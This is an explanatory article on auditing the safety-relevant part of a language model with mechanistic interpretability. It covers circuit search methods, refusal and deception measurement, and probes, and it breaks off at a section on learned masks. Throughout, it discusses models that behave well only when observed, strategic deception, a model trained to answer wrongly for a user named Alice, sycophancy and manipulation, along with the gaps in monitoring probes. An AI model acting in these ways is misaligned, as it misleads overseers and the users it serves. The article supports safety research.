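# Auditing only the safety-relevant part of a large neural network

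## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Auditing the safety-relevant part of a neural network means finding the part that bears on one safety question, such as how a language model reasons about the people it talks to, and inspecting only that part. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internals of trained networks to explain how they produce their outputs. It responds to two difficulties: large models are too big for anyone to inspect completely, and tests of their outputs don't show what they would do in untested situations.

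A language model turns text into numbers, repeatedly multiplies and adds them, and produces a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Most of the multipliers are the model's weights, or parameters. Neural networks have millions to trillions of parameters, according to Goodfire (2026), an interpretability company. Developers design a training process that sets these values, rather than choosing them directly. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, that in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms. A person who spent one second on each weight of a 100-billion-weight model would need more than three thousand years and would learn little, because a weight means almost nothing in isolation. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others and most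 neurons seem to perform many distinct functions, which makes such networks seem impossible to understand, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*.

Testing outputs takes much less work, but it measures only average behavior. Suppose testers try 10,000 prompts and see no harmful answer. They can then say, with 95% confidence, that the model fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts of that kind. If the model answers a million such prompts a day, it could still fail about 300 times daily, and the estimate covers only prompts that resemble the test set. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Chris Olah (2023) described the mismatch between this evidence and what safety requires. People want to be able to claim that "a model will never manipulate us". Let h(x) be 1 if the model manipulates someone on input x, and 0 otherwise. Testing estimates the average of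 h over some collection of inputs, but the claim requires h(x) = 0 for every x, including inputs unlike any in the model's training data.

The mismatch matters most if a model behaves well because it is under observation. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that models know they are language models and will know, for example, that someone is probably monitoring their written reasoning. A harmless model and one that behaves well only under observation could give identical answers throughout a test, but their weights must differ because the models would act differently elsewhere.

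### The five steps

The proposal is to look for that difference in a part of the network that is small enough to read. It has five steps.

1. Specify the question. "Is this model deceptive?" gives a search nothing to work with. The auditor needs inputs on which the behaviour does and does not occur, and a number, measured on the model's output, that tells the two apart.
2. Locate the part. The auditor searches the network for the components that influence that number. They make up the relevant part, and everything else is the remainder.
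3. Test it. The auditor disables the remainder to see whether the behaviour survives, then disables the relevant part to see whether the behaviour disappears.
4. Read it. The auditor works out what each component in the relevant part represents and how the components combine, until there is a description of the procedure that the network follows.
5. Argue about the remainder. The auditor gives reasons why nothing in the unread portion could overturn the conclusion.

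The audit saves work only if the relevant part is small in absolute terms. One per cent of a 100-billion-weight model is still a billion weights. The fifth step must also take less work than reading the rest of the model. Critics focus on that step because an unread component might carry out the behaviour the audit was meant to exclude.

### A network as a graph

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that is easy to draw as a diagram of parts and connections. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. This list, called the residual stream, runs through the whole network. At every layer, components read from it, compute something and add the result back.

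Two sorts of component do this. An attention head moves information from one token to another: at each position it computes a score for every token up to that point, then brings over information mainly from the tokens with the highest scores. A neuron works at a single position. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes the sum through a curve that flattens most negative values to roughly zero, and adds its output to the stream. If x is the stream as it enters a layer, then the stream as it leaves is

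x + (outputs of the attention heads) + (outputs of the neurons).

Because each layer only adds to the stream, a component can read the output of any component in any earlier layer. The network is therefore a directed graph whose nodes are units of computation and whose edges are the connections that carry one unit's output to another.

Researchers choose what counts as a node, and the size of that unit is the granularity of the graph. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers have used as a standard test case, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. With heads as nodes, the graph has 144 nodes and 9,504 possible connections from a head in one layer to a head in a later one. With neurons as nodes, it has 36,864 nodes and more than 600 million such connections. A coarse graph is quick to search, but each of its nodes is complicated, and someone still has to explain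 it.

A circuit is a subgraph that carries out one behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) published one that is small enough to describe completely. It comes from a model trained on Python code with nearly all of its weights held at zero, which makes circuits easier to separate. A Python string can open with a single or double quotation mark and must close with the same kind. The circuit that predicts the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at an opening mark of either kind, and a second neuron takes a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. Several layers later, an attention head at the end of the string uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there. The model then predicts a double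 mark if the copied value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

The evidence that a set of nodes produces a behaviour comes from ablation. Researchers replace a node's activity with something uninformative, which can be zero, the node's average activity or its activity on some other input, and see how the output changes. Gao and colleagues used the average over the training text. When they ablated everything outside a circuit, the model still performed the task, which indicates that the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour on the inputs tested. When they ablated only the circuit, performance fell severely, which indicates that the circuit is necessary.

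### Features and superposition

The function of each neuron in the quotation-mark circuit can be described in a sentence, which is not true of most neurons in ordinary models. Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers who tried to interpret networks neuron by neuron found that single neurons respond to several kinds of thing, and that attention heads have the same problem. Many researchers therefore look for features instead, which are directions in the network's activity that represent recognisable concepts and are usually spread across many neurons.

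The leading explanation for neurons with mixed roles is superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons. For example, two neurons can store three features, A, B and C. On a graph with one neuron's activity on each axis, the features are three arrows at 120 degrees to each other. If A alone is active with strength 1, a readout along A's arrow gives 1, and readouts along the other two give −0.5. A later neuron that ignores negative values will recover the right answer. If A and B are active together, both readouts fall to 0.5 because the signals interfere. Superposition therefore works well when features are rare enough that they seldom coincide, as most concepts are in text. For an auditor, it means that neither neuron is "the neuron for A", and that a relevant part made up of whole neurons will include unrelated concepts.

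Researchers still dispute whether networks compute with features in this sense. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, raised the problem in a comment on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a written dialogue between Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues. He imagined a model that draws animals on request. Its first half turns the request into fifty quantities, such as furriness and tail length, and its second half draws from those quantities alone. A search for features in the second half would probably find "giraffe" and "elephant", because the data clusters that way, although nothing in that half uses the concept of a giraffe. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that rarely active features suit a language model better than they suit the drawing model, because a language model can do a huge number of tasks but performs roughly one at a time. This is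 a reasonable defence of features in general, but it does not show that a network uses the particular direction an auditor has labelled "deception".

### Where the idea came from

Researchers were discussing audits of networks' internals by 2019, when Evan Hubinger described Olah's position in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Hubinger also discussed rewarding a model during training for being transparent, much as teachers ask students to show their work, and noted that this might produce a model that only looks transparent.

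A proposal to single out one part followed in 2021. Quintin Pope took up an existing suggestion that interpretability tools might locate the "human values" subnetwork of a powerful model, and sketched a way of extracting it. A second model would learn to select a small piece of the large one. The piece would sit between newly initialised layers, and the assembled network would then receive further training, once on a task that calls for a model of human values and separately on several unrelated tasks. The reward for the selecting model would be

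R = (performance on the target task) − a × (average performance on the unrelated tasks) − b × (size of the piece),

where a and b set the strength of the two penalties. The first penalty excludes pieces that help with any task whatever. The second favours small pieces, which Pope expected to be easier to analyse and less likely to bring along something dangerous, such as a component pursuing goals of its own. Pope had no experiments to report, and wanted the piece as a source of values for aligning an AI system rather than as an object to inspect. But a search that trades performance on one task against size is already the second step of the audit.

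The proposal shares its aim with Olah's 2023 note, which is to support a claim about what a model will never do, but its method is different. Olah hoped that researchers could cover all of a model's behaviour by enumerating a complete set of its features, which the note calls a "vague, highly speculative idea". The note does not offer a way to do this by examining only part of the network.

Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research and was sceptical of mechanistic interpretability as a whole, included the shortcut in a list in the December 2023 dialogue. The list grew out of an argument about how much of a model an explanation has to cover. Researchers can score an explanation by substituting it for the model's real computation and measuring how well the result predicts text, on a scale where simple word-frequency statistics score 0% and the full model scores 100%. By Greenblatt's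 rough figures, any score under 98% reduces GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5. An explanation that scored 90% might account only for abilities that raise no safety concern and leave out whatever makes GPT-4 more dangerous. Nanda replied that much of the safety-relevant difference between the two models probably comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 gets something right and GPT-3.5 gets it wrong.

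Greenblatt then listed ways interpretability might be useful without explaining 99% of a model. The first was to explain more than 98% of only the safety-relevant components. Greenblatt also raised the concern that explaining them that well seems very hard without understanding the other components too. Greenblatt was recording a hope that other people might hold, and did not predict that it would work. Nanda's remark is the better argument for trying, because if the dangerous abilities are concentrated in a few places, an audit can ignore much of the rest of the model. But the remark was a conjecture, and Nanda gave no measurement of how concentrated those abilities are.

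By late 2025, Gao and colleagues had concluded that understanding a frontier model across everything it was trained on would take a prohibitive amount of computation, and had proposed "seeking to understand less". They would train a sparser companion model to mirror the large model's internal activity on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as deception, refusal and goal-seeking. They expected the result to fall short of a full account of the model but to be useful in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. Leo Gao, the paper's first author, later wrote in the post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the approach might serve to understand "only a small slice of an existing model". The post adds a second approach, which is to make only part of a network sparse and to use gradient routing, a training technique that confines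 what a network learns from chosen examples to a chosen region.

The general proposal has identifiable sources, but none of them supports with figures the more specific claim that the part of a model responsible for social reasoning is small enough to read. They give neither the size of that part nor the largest size a team could handle. Two remarks suggest that size could be a problem. In the dialogue, Nanda expected deception to split into many smaller and subtler features, in a way that is "somewhat continuous with social modelling as a whole", which would leave the relevant part without a clear boundary. Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to the forum post in which Gao announced the sparse-network paper (2025), observed that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels, which is about the size of the quotation-mark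 circuit.

### How it differs from full reverse engineering and from detectors

Full reverse engineering aims to explain the whole network. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three stages: decompose the network into components, describe what each component does, and check the descriptions. They contrast reverse engineering with concept-based interpretability, which starts with a concept people care about and looks for components that match it. The partial audit combines the two by using a human concept to decide where to look, then applying the three stages to what it finds there.

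Starting with a concept has a known hazard. Olah warns that someone who searches a network with a plausible hypothesis in mind will often find evidence for it even when it is false, because so much of the computation correlates with the hypothesis. The example is an image-recognition network with a detector for dogs' heads. One layer earlier, the network has only separate detectors for snouts, fur, eyes and the like, but their combined activity predicts a dog's head very accurately, so a researcher looking for a dog-head detector in that layer will seem to find one. Full reverse engineering appeals to Olah largely because the researcher starts with no hypothesis to confirm. Gao's post also argues for full reverse engineering on the grounds that future AI systems will probably look very different from current ones, and a safety method is more likely to keep working on them if people understand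 why it works now.

The detector, which researchers call a probe, requires relatively few resources. To build one for deception, a researcher collects examples of deceptive and honest behaviour, records the network's activity a on each at some middle layer, and fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that the score w·a + b is high for the deceptive examples and low for the honest ones. The finished probe can monitor a model in use with almost no extra computation. When Oliver Habryka, another participant in the dialogue, suggested watching for neurons associated with murder and deception, Greenblatt answered that training a probe would be more effective, since it does not require anyone to decide in advance which units of the network matter. Nanda has since become "a big convert to probes", according to the 80,000 Hours interview, and praises them as simple, boring and effective.

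A probe can flag possible deception, but it does not explain the mechanism. As in Olah's dog-head example, a high score shows that information about deception is present at that layer, but not whether or how the network uses it. A low score does not show that the network is incapable of deceiving, since the deception might take a form that the training examples did not include. A probe may be adequate for a developer who wants to catch some bad behaviour in deployment, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a model will never behave badly.

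The partial audit takes more work than a probe because it has to supply the explanation a probe lacks, and locating the relevant part is only the first step. In the dialogue, Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, objected to treating a small subgraph as an explanation. Even if only a handful of attention heads matter for a behaviour, someone still has to show that a proposed description of what they do is correct. Nanda agreed that researchers need to assign a meaning to the nodes, the connections and the intermediate states. Greenblatt allowed that tracing connections between components and intervening on them could improve on a probe, if researchers actually do that work.

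## Turning a safety question into a search target

Before searching, the auditor has to choose a set of prompts, something to contrast them with, a measure of the behaviour and a granularity. These choices largely determine which components the search returns.

Most search methods compare two runs of the model. In their 2023 dialogue, Greenblatt and colleagues sketched a study of refusal that would change one word of a request, from "bomb" to "carrot", and record which components respond. Processing that the two runs share, such as parsing the request's grammar, cancels out. The two prompts form a contrast pair, which should differ only in the property under study. A bomb and a carrot differ in more than harmfulness, so researchers usually average over many pairs.

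Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe constructing good pairs as the bottleneck that has kept circuit searches mostly to a few standard tasks. Before running a search, their software checks, among other things, that both prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens, that a single token settles the answer, and that the model already answers correctly often enough. The toolkit supports searches on fifteen of its sixteen built-in tasks. The exception is instruction following, which has no natural contrast. Two of the search methods need no contrast, but without one, general language processing doesn't cancel out and can be included in the part of the network they return.

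### Refusal: an easy case

Chat models tend to refuse in stock phrases, which makes refusal easy to measure. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) uses the tokens that most often begin a given model's refusals. If P is the total probability that the model assigns to those tokens at the start of its answer, the measure is

log(P / (1 − P)).

Suppose P is 0.9 for the bomb request and 0.02 for the carrot request. The measure is then 2.2 and −3.9 respectively, and the search looks for components that account for the gap. The logarithm keeps the measure sensitive when P is near 0 or 1. A component that raises P from 0.99 to 0.999 hardly changes the probability, but it moves the measure from 4.6 to 6.9.

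The contrast between prompts is also manageable. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) edits a model's weights to change what it refuses. It pairs one harmless prompt, "Write three adjectives that describe a day", with harmful variants of roughly the same structure and complexity. Its measure compares refusal openings such as "I must politely decline" with compliant ones such as "Sure! Allow me to".

Opening words indicate refusal more reliably in some models than in others. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) found that in one audio model, all 300 refusals began with "I'm" and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I". *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the probability of "I can't" to measure refusal in a small Llama model and got a weaker result. The phrase accounted for about 88% of refusals, and on a balanced sample its probability was higher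 for a refused prompt than for an answered one only about 76% of the time. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer need another step, because their first words belong to the reasoning. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) had to remove the reasoning before it could recognise refusals.

Even a good measure of the first token is only a proxy for behaviour, because a model could begin with an apology and then comply. *Causal Localization* therefore treats control over the first token as separate from control over behaviour, and uses a classifier to judge full answers. The choice of prompts also distorts the measurement. *Refusal in Language Models* discards harmful prompts that the model seems likely to answer, which gives a cleaner signal. But the Llama model in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* failed to refuse 37% of harmful prompts, and an auditor would particularly want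 to understand those failures.

### Deception: a hard case

Lies don't begin with a characteristic phrase. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in another entity to bring about some outcome. The answer "Yes, the documents are secure" could be true, mistaken, a line in a story or a lie. The tokens are the same in each case, and the right label depends on what the model believes and is trying to do.

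Contrast pairs have the same problem. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the President whether the facility he guards is secure after an incident. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave false assurances, but also described its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins. Smith and colleagues suspect that it was writing fiction, so a search that contrasted this prompt with an honest conversation might find the components for fiction. In another experiment, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and it maintained this so firmly that they think the prompt had changed its beliefs. A contrast built on that prompt would isolate a changed belief instead of a lie.

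Some forms of deception make good contrast pairs, but probably not the forms an auditor most needs to find. For example, researchers have trained a model to answer incorrectly when the user's name is Alice. An auditor could change only the name and measure the probability of the correct answer. The search would work well, but it would probably find a learned response to the name, since nothing suggests that the wrong answers are meant to make Alice believe anything in particular. Labels taken from a model's written reasoning are more convincing when that reasoning states an intention to deceive, but this method labels all unstated deception as honest.

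Smith and colleagues propose separating reflex from strategy by changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes with it. A dog that whines at the door to play outside may have learned only that whining opens doors. If it stops when its owner is clearly sceptical, it may be responding to what the owner thinks. The equivalent contrast for a language model would vary what the listener knows or believes. But a search based on that contrast would target the model's understanding of the listener, which is a capability and not a form of misbehaviour.

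### Targeting a capability instead

One reason to make that change deliberately is that it could help an auditor cover forms of manipulation nobody has seen. If manipulating people requires modelling them, then every act of manipulation has to use the components that do the modelling. An auditor who found all of those components, and understood everything the model does with their output, would have covered every form of manipulation without needing an example to begin. *Subsets and quotients in interpretability*, a forum post, suggests that a submodule that reasons about human psychology, which is a target of this kind, might deserve more study than one that does simple perception.

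The capability is also easier to measure. In a classic test of theory of mind, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box while she is away. In the contrasting story, Sally watches the move. The question in both is where Sally will look for the marble, and the measure is the model's score for "basket" minus its score for "box". Each story has a correct one-word answer, and the two texts are almost identical. However, a model could pass by using a rule such as "people look for things where they last saw them", without representing anyone's beliefs.

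The argument works only if the capability is necessary, and an experiment on persuasion casts doubt on that. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which a persuader reveals facts about three policy proposals to make a listener choose a particular one. A listener who hears every fact will choose a different proposal, so the persuader has to select which facts to reveal based on what the listener knows and values.

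The first listener was a computer program that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, won 65% of games when it could see the program's information and values. When it had to find these out by asking, it won 6%, no better than chance, while human persuaders won 29%. The researchers then replaced the program with people and assigned them values. Without being told what the listener knew or valued, o3 won 51% of games and human persuaders won 34%, but the difference was not statistically significant. o3 asked about the listener's knowledge or values only 0.4 times per game. The messages it sent to people would have persuaded the program in 2% of games.

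This suggests that a model can change people's minds with general arguments and a lot of information, without working out much about the individual. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment did not examine o3's internals. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 may have failed against the program because it planned poorly or because the program's replies were unhelpful. An auditor could also restrict the claim to manipulation that a model tailors to its victim. The capability would then be necessary almost by definition, but the audit would no longer cover other kinds of manipulation. Olah considered a similar restriction, to "deliberate" failures, and thought it very unclear how to capture them.

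Smith and colleagues discuss a different capability, knowingly saying something false, which they call necessary for deception. This capability also doesn't cover every case, because a persuader in the persuasion game can win by saying only true things and omitting the facts that would have changed the listener's choice.

The argument also assumes that modelling people is one thing. If deception splits into many subtle features that blend into social modelling, as Nanda expected in the 2023 dialogue, a search for deception will struggle to find it. A search for social modelling would include those features but have no obvious place to stop, because explaining a sum to a child and predicting a character's next line both require some model of a person. Smith and colleagues add that a pattern of behaviour need not have its own mechanism. A chess program that searches through possible moves may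 often play a discovered attack, in which one piece moves to unmask an attack by another, even though no component represents discovered attacks. Manipulation could arise from general planning in the same way.

A search can hide this problem by returning a single circuit anyway. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. They scored circuits on a scale where 1 means the circuit alone matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes, so the two tasks use different mechanisms. Yet a search on the mixture returned one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. An auditor who finds one circuit that passes a varied set of theory-of-mind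 tests may likewise have found several unrelated mechanisms combined.

Finally, the part has to be much smaller than the model. There is reason to doubt this even before measuring it, because language models learn from text that people wrote for other people, and predicting such text often depends on what the writer knew and wanted. Covering more situations also enlarges the part. If two circuits have k edges each, and a fraction J of the edges found in either circuit are in both, together they contain 2k/(1 + J) distinct edges. Rai and colleagues compared circuits for recalling the first and the eighth object in a list, each containing 5% of the model's edges, and found J = 0.41. Together, the two circuits contain about 7.1% of the model's edges and cover only two versions of a very narrow task.

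*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, another forum post, expressed scepticism that finding circuits relevant to "deception/social modeling" would help with auditing for deception. The capability argument partly answers this by giving a reason to look for those circuits. But that reason is only as strong as these three assumptions, and one of them, necessity, already looks doubtful for ordinary persuasion.

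### How the prompts fix the answer

A search can fail because of the contrasting prompts alone. *CircuitSteer* (2026) kept the same multiple-choice examples of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and varied only the prompts it compared them with. When those prompts were ordinary web or Wikipedia text, the resulting circuit had no effect on sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B, because the search could not separate sycophancy from the multiple-choice format.

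Rewording the prompts can also change which circuit a search finds. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) used several sentence templates to search GPT-2 small for the circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuits fell into two groups with almost no overlap, and the paper concludes that the model uses different circuits for different templates.

Low overlap is weak evidence for that conclusion. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept a copying task fixed and changed only how common the words were. They also got circuits that looked different, but circuits found with rare words worked on common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Networks often have several ways to produce the same result, and small differences in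 the prompts can change which one a search finds.

Rai and colleagues provide better evidence that prompts can change the mechanism. They tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task still worked on another, and circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs of versions. The circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task and 0.27 on recalling the eighth. Circuits did transfer in both directions between every pair of sequence-completion tasks, but an auditor cannot assume that a circuit found with stories about Sally also handles a sales conversation. A model may also behave differently in an invented scenario if it recognises the scenario as a test.

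### Choosing the granularity

The choice of unit affects both what the search can find and how good the result looks. If each node is a whole layer of neurons, a search that includes one relevant neuron in GPT-2 small must also include the other 3,071 in its layer. Finer units avoid this, but they need careful definitions. In Seth and colleagues' toolkit, a "neuron" can mean one of the layer's internal units or, by default, one of the numbers that the layer reads from and writes to the residual stream, so two audits that report counts of relevant neurons could be counting different things.

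A similar issue arises when a search selects only one of a node's outgoing connections but the test of the circuit keeps them all. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this looser test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. An audit that reports a small part should therefore test exactly that part, at the same granularity it used to measure the part's size.

### From some inputs to all inputs

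A circuit describes what a model does on a particular distribution of prompts, whereas a safety claim covers every input. *Subsets and quotients* frames this as a difference between two ways of simplifying a network. A simplification can explain part of the network's behaviour exactly and leave the rest unexplained, like one chapter of a book, or it can describe all of the behaviour roughly, like a summary.

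Let f be the function from inputs to outputs that the network computes. A "chapter" is f restricted to a subset of inputs, and a "summary" is q(f(x)) for every input x, where q keeps only some property of the output, such as whether it is manipulative. "This model never manipulates anyone" is a claim about a summary, but a circuit search produces a chapter. The post recommends combining the two by first dividing the network into modules and then studying the important ones in detail, but reports little existing work on how to divide it.

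Adding more prompts has limited benefit because the usual search averages each component's effect over all of them. A component with an effect of 5 on one prompt in a thousand, and none on the rest, has an average effect of 0.005. It ranks below a component with an effect of 0.05 on every prompt, and a search that keeps the highest scores will drop it. The part selected for auditing could therefore omit a rare but dangerous behaviour even though the prompts included it.

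In the comments on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a mathematician asked whether small regions of data might each have a valid explanation even if no explanation holds for all of them together. Another commenter argued that a perfect answer to even one question about a model requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates it. The capability argument is meant to meet that demand without examining the whole network. If all manipulation had to pass through one part, the auditor could locate that part with a limited set of prompts and still draw a conclusion about every input. But the evidence that all manipulation passes through that part also comes from experiments on limited sets of prompts.

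## Searching with interventions, gradients and learned masks

Once the auditor has fixed the prompts, the measure and the granularity, an algorithm selects the edges that belong in the relevant part. One family of algorithms changes edges and records how the output changes. Another estimates those changes from gradients, and a third trains an adjustable switch on every edge at the same time. All three take the network's graph, a set of contrast pairs and a measure, and return a subgraph. They differ in how much computation they need and in what they miss.

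A very small network is enough to show the differences. Nodes A and B feed node D, and nodes C and D feed the output M:

D = min(A + B, 2)

M = 3D + C

D is the sum of its inputs, capped at 2. Real networks have similar limits. For example, an attention head that already gives one token nearly all of its attention cannot give it much more. On the clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, A is 3, B is 1 and C is 1, so D is 2 and M is 7. On the contrasting prompt, called the corrupted prompt, A, B, C, D and M are all 0.

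### Removing edges one at a time

Activation patching measures an edge's effect directly. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores every node's activity, then runs it on the clean prompt while one edge carries the stored value of its source node. Patching the edge from A to D gives D = min(0 + 1, 2) = 1, and M falls from 7 to 4. Patching the edge from B to D has no effect, because A alone is enough to keep D at 2. Patching the edge to the output lowers M by 1 for C and by 6 for D.

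In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) turned repeated patching into an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It needs the graph, the prompts and a threshold τ.

1. Start with the whole graph and order the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges one by one and replace each edge's value with its corrupted value.
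3. Measure how much this increases the mismatch between the subgraph's output and the full model's. If the increase is less than τ, delete the edge, so that it carries its corrupted value for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore it.
4. After the last node, return the edges that remain.

The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the full model gives token t the probability P(t) and the subgraph gives it Q(t), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of P(t) × log(P(t) / Q(t)). It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

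In the small network, the fall in M can serve as the mismatch, with τ = 0.5. ACDC keeps both edges into the output, deletes the edge from B to D and keeps the edge from A to D. The remaining three edges still give M = 7.

ACDC's result can depend on the order in which it tests edges. Suppose B were also 3 on the clean prompt. Either A or B alone could then keep D at 2, so ACDC would delete whichever edge it tested first and keep the other. The circuit would reproduce the behaviour but omit a backup that the full model could use. Conmy and colleagues found one case among their own tasks where the order changed the result.

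ACDC's clearest success was on a task in GPT-2 small. After "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model assigns more probability to two-digit endings above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On other tasks, the results depended heavily on the metric and on the values that replaced the deleted edges. ACDC also tended to miss attention heads that lower the score of the correct answer, recovering them only at very small thresholds. An auditor would want to know about these heads because a component that suppresses a behaviour helps explain when it appears.

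The main obstacle is computing time, since ACDC needs a run of the model for every edge and every contrast pair. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. This exceeds the 9,504 connections between heads because it includes the layers of neurons and the model's input and output, and counts three separate inputs for each head. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports that an ACDC search of this graph took 5.2 hours with 200 examples on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). CodeLlama-13B, a model from Meta that writes code, has about 119 times as many edges and 111 times as many weights. If the time grows in proportion to both, the same search would take about eight years.

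Searching for individual neurons takes even more compute. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) treats a neuron as a separate node at each token, and so counts 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-weight model, on a 1,024-token prompt.

### Estimating effects from gradients

A gradient gives the rate at which M changes when an activity changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all the activities at once, and attribution patching uses them to estimate what activation patching would have measured. For an activity a,

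estimated change in M = (a on the corrupted prompt − a on the clean prompt) × ∂M/∂a,

where the gradient ∂M/∂a comes from the clean run. If the activity consists of several numbers, the estimate is the sum of their products.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the formula to edges, using the gradient at the receiving node's input. For each pair of prompts, edge attribution patching (EAP) runs the model once on each prompt and makes one backward pass to score every edge, however many there are. It then averages the absolute values of each edge's scores over all the pairs and keeps the k edges with the highest averages.

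The table compares the estimates with the true effects in the small network. Its last column uses a refinement, integrated gradients.

| Edge | Clean value | Corrupted value | True change in M | Gradient estimate | Integrated gradients, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → D | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3.6 |
| B → D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 |
| C → output | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D → output | 2 | 0 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

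The gradient estimate is exact for the two edges into the output, where M changes at a constant rate, but it fails for the edge from A to D. On the clean prompt, A + B is 4, well above D's ceiling, so a slight change in A doesn't affect D and the gradient is 0. The much larger change in A from 3 to 0 does affect D. If the auditor kept only the edges with non-zero scores, D would receive only corrupted values, and M would be 1 instead of 7.

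Errors like this are common in real models. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates correlated only weakly with the true effects (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large. EAP still recovered known circuits better than ACDC overall, since a ranking can be useful even when individual estimates are poor. But the ranking also contains serious mistakes. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that one head in GPT-2 small, which detects repeated tokens, ranks 7th by true effect but 27th by estimated effect. Adding a second-order term, which accounts for changes in the gradient, moved the head up to 12th.

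Kramár and colleagues identify ceilings and cancellation as two common reasons why estimates miss important nodes. As an example of cancellation, suppose a node raises M by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through later layers. Its true effect is 1, but if the estimate of the indirect part is a quarter too large, the two parts cancel and the score is 0. To correct for ceilings, they recalculate each head's attention exactly before applying the gradient. To correct for cancellation, they repeat the backward pass with a different layer's gradient blocked each time, so that the opposing parts don't always cancel.

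Kramár and colleagues then patch the highest-scoring nodes exactly, which exposes any that the estimate overrated. Underrated nodes are a bigger problem for an auditor, because they end up in the remainder. To look for them, the researchers patch random groups of low-scoring nodes together, which lets them put a statistical limit on the size of any effect they have missed. That limit applies only to the kind of prompts they used. Researchers were still looking for better corrections in October 2026, when *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) tested whether errors measured on some components or prompts could improve the estimates for others, after accounting for the computation the measurements required.

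Hanna and colleagues deal with ceilings by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. Their method, EAP-IG, adds integrated gradients to EAP:

score = (a on the corrupted prompt − a on the clean prompt) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / m.

Here gₖ is the gradient when the model's input is k/m of the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Tokens are discrete, so the method blends their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them. Hanna and colleagues found that m = 5 was enough, which means EAP-IG takes up to five times as long as EAP.

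With five blends of the small network's inputs, A + B takes the values 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The gradient is 3 for the first two, which are below the ceiling, and 0 for the others, so its average is 1.2. The edge from A to D now scores −3 × 1.2 = −3.6, close to its true effect of −3. However, the edge from B to D scores −1.2 and outranks C's edge to the output, even though patching B's edge changes nothing. A circuit of the three highest-scoring edges gives M = 6, while the three that ACDC kept give 7.

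Blending also lets the search use KL divergence as its measure. When the unaltered model runs on the clean prompt, the divergence from its own output is 0, the minimum, so the gradient is also 0 and plain EAP would give every edge a score of 0. Hanna and colleagues tested both methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small and found that EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful than EAP's on many of them, although circuits based on exact patching sometimes beat both.

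### Learning a mask

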